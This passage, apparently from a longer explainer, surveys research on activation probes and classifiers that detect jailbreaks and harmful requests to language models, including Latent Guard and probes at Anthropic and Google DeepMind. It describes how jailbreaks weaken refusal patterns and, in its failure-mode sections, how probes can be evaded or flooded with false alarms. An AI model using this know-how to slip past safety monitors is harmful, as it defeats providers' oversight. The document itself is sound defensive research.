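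This result may matter for the wording of a harm field. Steering against the refusal direction tended to produce agreeable words such as "Certainly". If a jailbreak has a similar effect, the model would tend to fill in the field with "yes". For a harmful answer, that would be correct if the field is worded "is this harmful?" but wrong if it is worded "is this safe?". Nobody appears to have tested this on an emitted signal.

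### What jailbreaks change

Zhao and colleagues measured both patterns in prompts that had defeated a model's refusals. Optimised suffixes and ready-made jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal pattern, but some of these prompts still scored high on harmfulness. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well, so a detector based on that score would miss those prompts.

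In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in five model families and also measured the patterns while the model wrote its answer. The table below shows their results for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both patterns during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | Strong | Weak | Strong |
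| Prompts rewritten by another model (PAIR) | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Requests disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

PAIR is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal pattern was strong. The two directions clearly don't determine the model's behaviour on their own. The last column is more useful to a provider because it shows that even when a disguise hid the harm in the request, some of the harmfulness pattern returned within the first 32 tokens of the answer. This fits the finding behind *Any-Depth Alignment* that harmful conversations become easier to distinguish as the answer grows, and is a reason to keep reading the activations after the model starts writing.

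Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harmfulness pattern would bring the refusal pattern with it. If p_harm and p_refuse are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, the loss for a harmful request is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

Here m is the minimum similarity that training aims for. If m is 0.4, p_harm is 0.5 and p_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0.3, because only p_refuse is below m. The full method also applies this loss to the answer, penalizes both patterns on harmless requests and trains the model on written refusals. It cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5 7B. The attacks were standard, so an attacker who targeted both patterns might do better. Linking the patterns could also make a harmfulness detector less useful as a second check, because an attack that suppressed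 one pattern would be more likely to suppress the other.

### A detector built on the harmfulness pattern

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a new request with the average harmful and the average harmless request. It needs only 100 examples of each. Let h_l be the activations at the end of the request in layer l, and let a_l and b_l be the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Over L layers, the score is

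Δ = (1/L) Σ_l [ cos(h_l, a_l) − cos(h_l, b_l) ]

Latent Guard labels the request harmful if Δ is positive. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3 on the requests that each model had handled wrongly. Each cell gives the share of requests that Latent Guard labelled correctly, followed by the share for Llama Guard 3.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with optimised suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
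| Jailbreaks using persuasion | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Jailbreaks using templates | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

Latent Guard usually did better, by a wide margin on persuasion. But its results varied a lot between models, and the comparison doesn't use the same false alarm rate for both detectors. Mishra and colleagues, who did control for false alarms, found activation monitors had only a modest advantage over the model's own refusals.

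The harmfulness pattern also persisted after fine-tuning attacks. Training on up to 400 harmful examples made the models start answering harmful requests but hardly changed Δ, so a provider that sells fine-tuning could still read the pattern in a customer's altered model. However, this training wasn't meant to change Δ, and an attacker who knew about the detector might try to change it.

### How a linear probe works

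A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For activations h_1 to h_d, weights w_1 to w_d and a constant b,

s = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_d·h_d + b

The developer can turn the probe's score s into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose a tiny model had three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with b = −0.5. Then s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%. The probe would raise an alarm at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. To find the weights, the developer records the model's activations on labelled examples and trains the probe to predict the labels from them, without changing the model.

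A probe needs very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

An instruction about format or wording can affect a probe's score only by changing the model's activations. If a user demands a one-letter answer, the model may leave out the harm field, but the software still computes the score. The score isn't a token, so the user can't prefill it or get the model to copy a false one. Some instructions do change the activations; Epifantsev and colleagues found that a multiple-choice format moved Llama's activations away from the refusal direction. But an attacker needs a change that lowers the probe's particular weighted sum, and without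 the weights or the score he has little to guide him.

### Probes in commercial systems

Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes at detecting attempts to get help with biological weapons (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). All the detectors read only the request. The better probes performed better than a classifier that used about 2% of the main model's computation but worse than one that used about 9%. Among these probes, the one that used the least computation needed only about 0.1%. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better still, performing about as well as a separate classifier that added 25% to the computation while adding only about 4%. These percentages are rough because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The tests also used recorded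 attacks by people who were targeting other models and didn't know about the probes. Probes could do worse under direct attack, according to the study, partly because they depend on the model being attacked.

A probe that also reads the answer is trained on labels that describe whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful only in its last paragraph, simple training would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to prevent this. They averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm. With fifteen scores of −2 and one of 10, for example, the average is −1.25, which still indicates a harmless answer. They also used a softmax to give positions with high average scores more weight in training. If one position has an average score of −4 and another 3, the weights are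 about 0.1% and 99.9%. Low scores on the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange are therefore barely penalized, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

The best probe let through about 1.4% of the recorded jailbreaks when its threshold was set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that read fewer layers missed more. The traffic figures given earlier for Anthropic's cascade with a probe come from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation.

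*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The researchers trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including prompts of about 900,000 tokens that were mostly code. The following table compares a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

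| Prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
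| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest token score instead causes false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to produce one high score by accident. One such probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average.

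The selected probe made about as many errors overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But if attacks were as rare as in the earlier examples, only about one alarm in 78 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade that sent only the uncertain cases to Flash. With 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error rate than either detector alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

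### Where probes fail

A probe may learn the style of its training examples instead of what makes them harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. The probes correctly labelled more than 98% of new examples from the same datasets, but often failed on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29% on harmful requests from HarmBench.

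The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests, the probes labelled at least 83% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Someone could deliberately cause false alarms by adding such words to harmless text.

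These probes had narrow training data and read only the last token. The Google DeepMind probe's training data included harmless security questions, and it flagged only 6.7% of new ones. More varied training data should therefore help, but a provider can't anticipate every kind of text.

Probes also have trouble applying a specific rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors used the rule they were supposed to enforce, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. Both probes and separate classifiers were just as accurate when the rule was removed or replaced with another. The detectors responded to general signs of wrongdoing. A provider that permits some security work and forbids the rest would need a model that reasons through the rule step by step. Such a model did pass a test designed to separate the rule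 from the scenario.

The user's prompt still shapes the activations a probe reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) shows that a few added words can have a large effect, though here the defender adds them. The software appends a short instruction to classify the request, reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and removes it before the model answers. On datasets the probe hadn't trained on, this raised the average AUC by up to about four points. Naming the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign" made almost no difference. But when the researchers instead told Llama only to read the message carefully, the AUC on one dataset fell from 83% to 63%. An attacker's words can presumably lower a probe's accuracy too.

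Optimised inputs have defeated probes, including the one that Sadhu and colleagues built, when the attacker had access to the model's weights.

### Probe, emitted signal and separate classifier

| | Linear probe | Emitted signal | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The activations for the request, and for the answer if the provider reads on | The whole conversation, including any answer written so far | The text that the provider sends it |
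| What it shares with the answer | The model's weights, context and activations | The model's weights and context, and usually the output text | Often some of the text, but not the weights |
| What an attacker must change, besides getting a harmful answer | The activations, so that their weighted sum stays below the threshold | The verdict's probability, or the text that the reader takes for the verdict | The text, so that a different model labels it harmless |

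A probe requires access to the model's activations, so a developer who rents a model through an API can't add one. The developer can still request a harm field or send the text to a separate classifier. A provider that runs the model itself can use all three methods, but it has to train a new probe for each new model because a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's.
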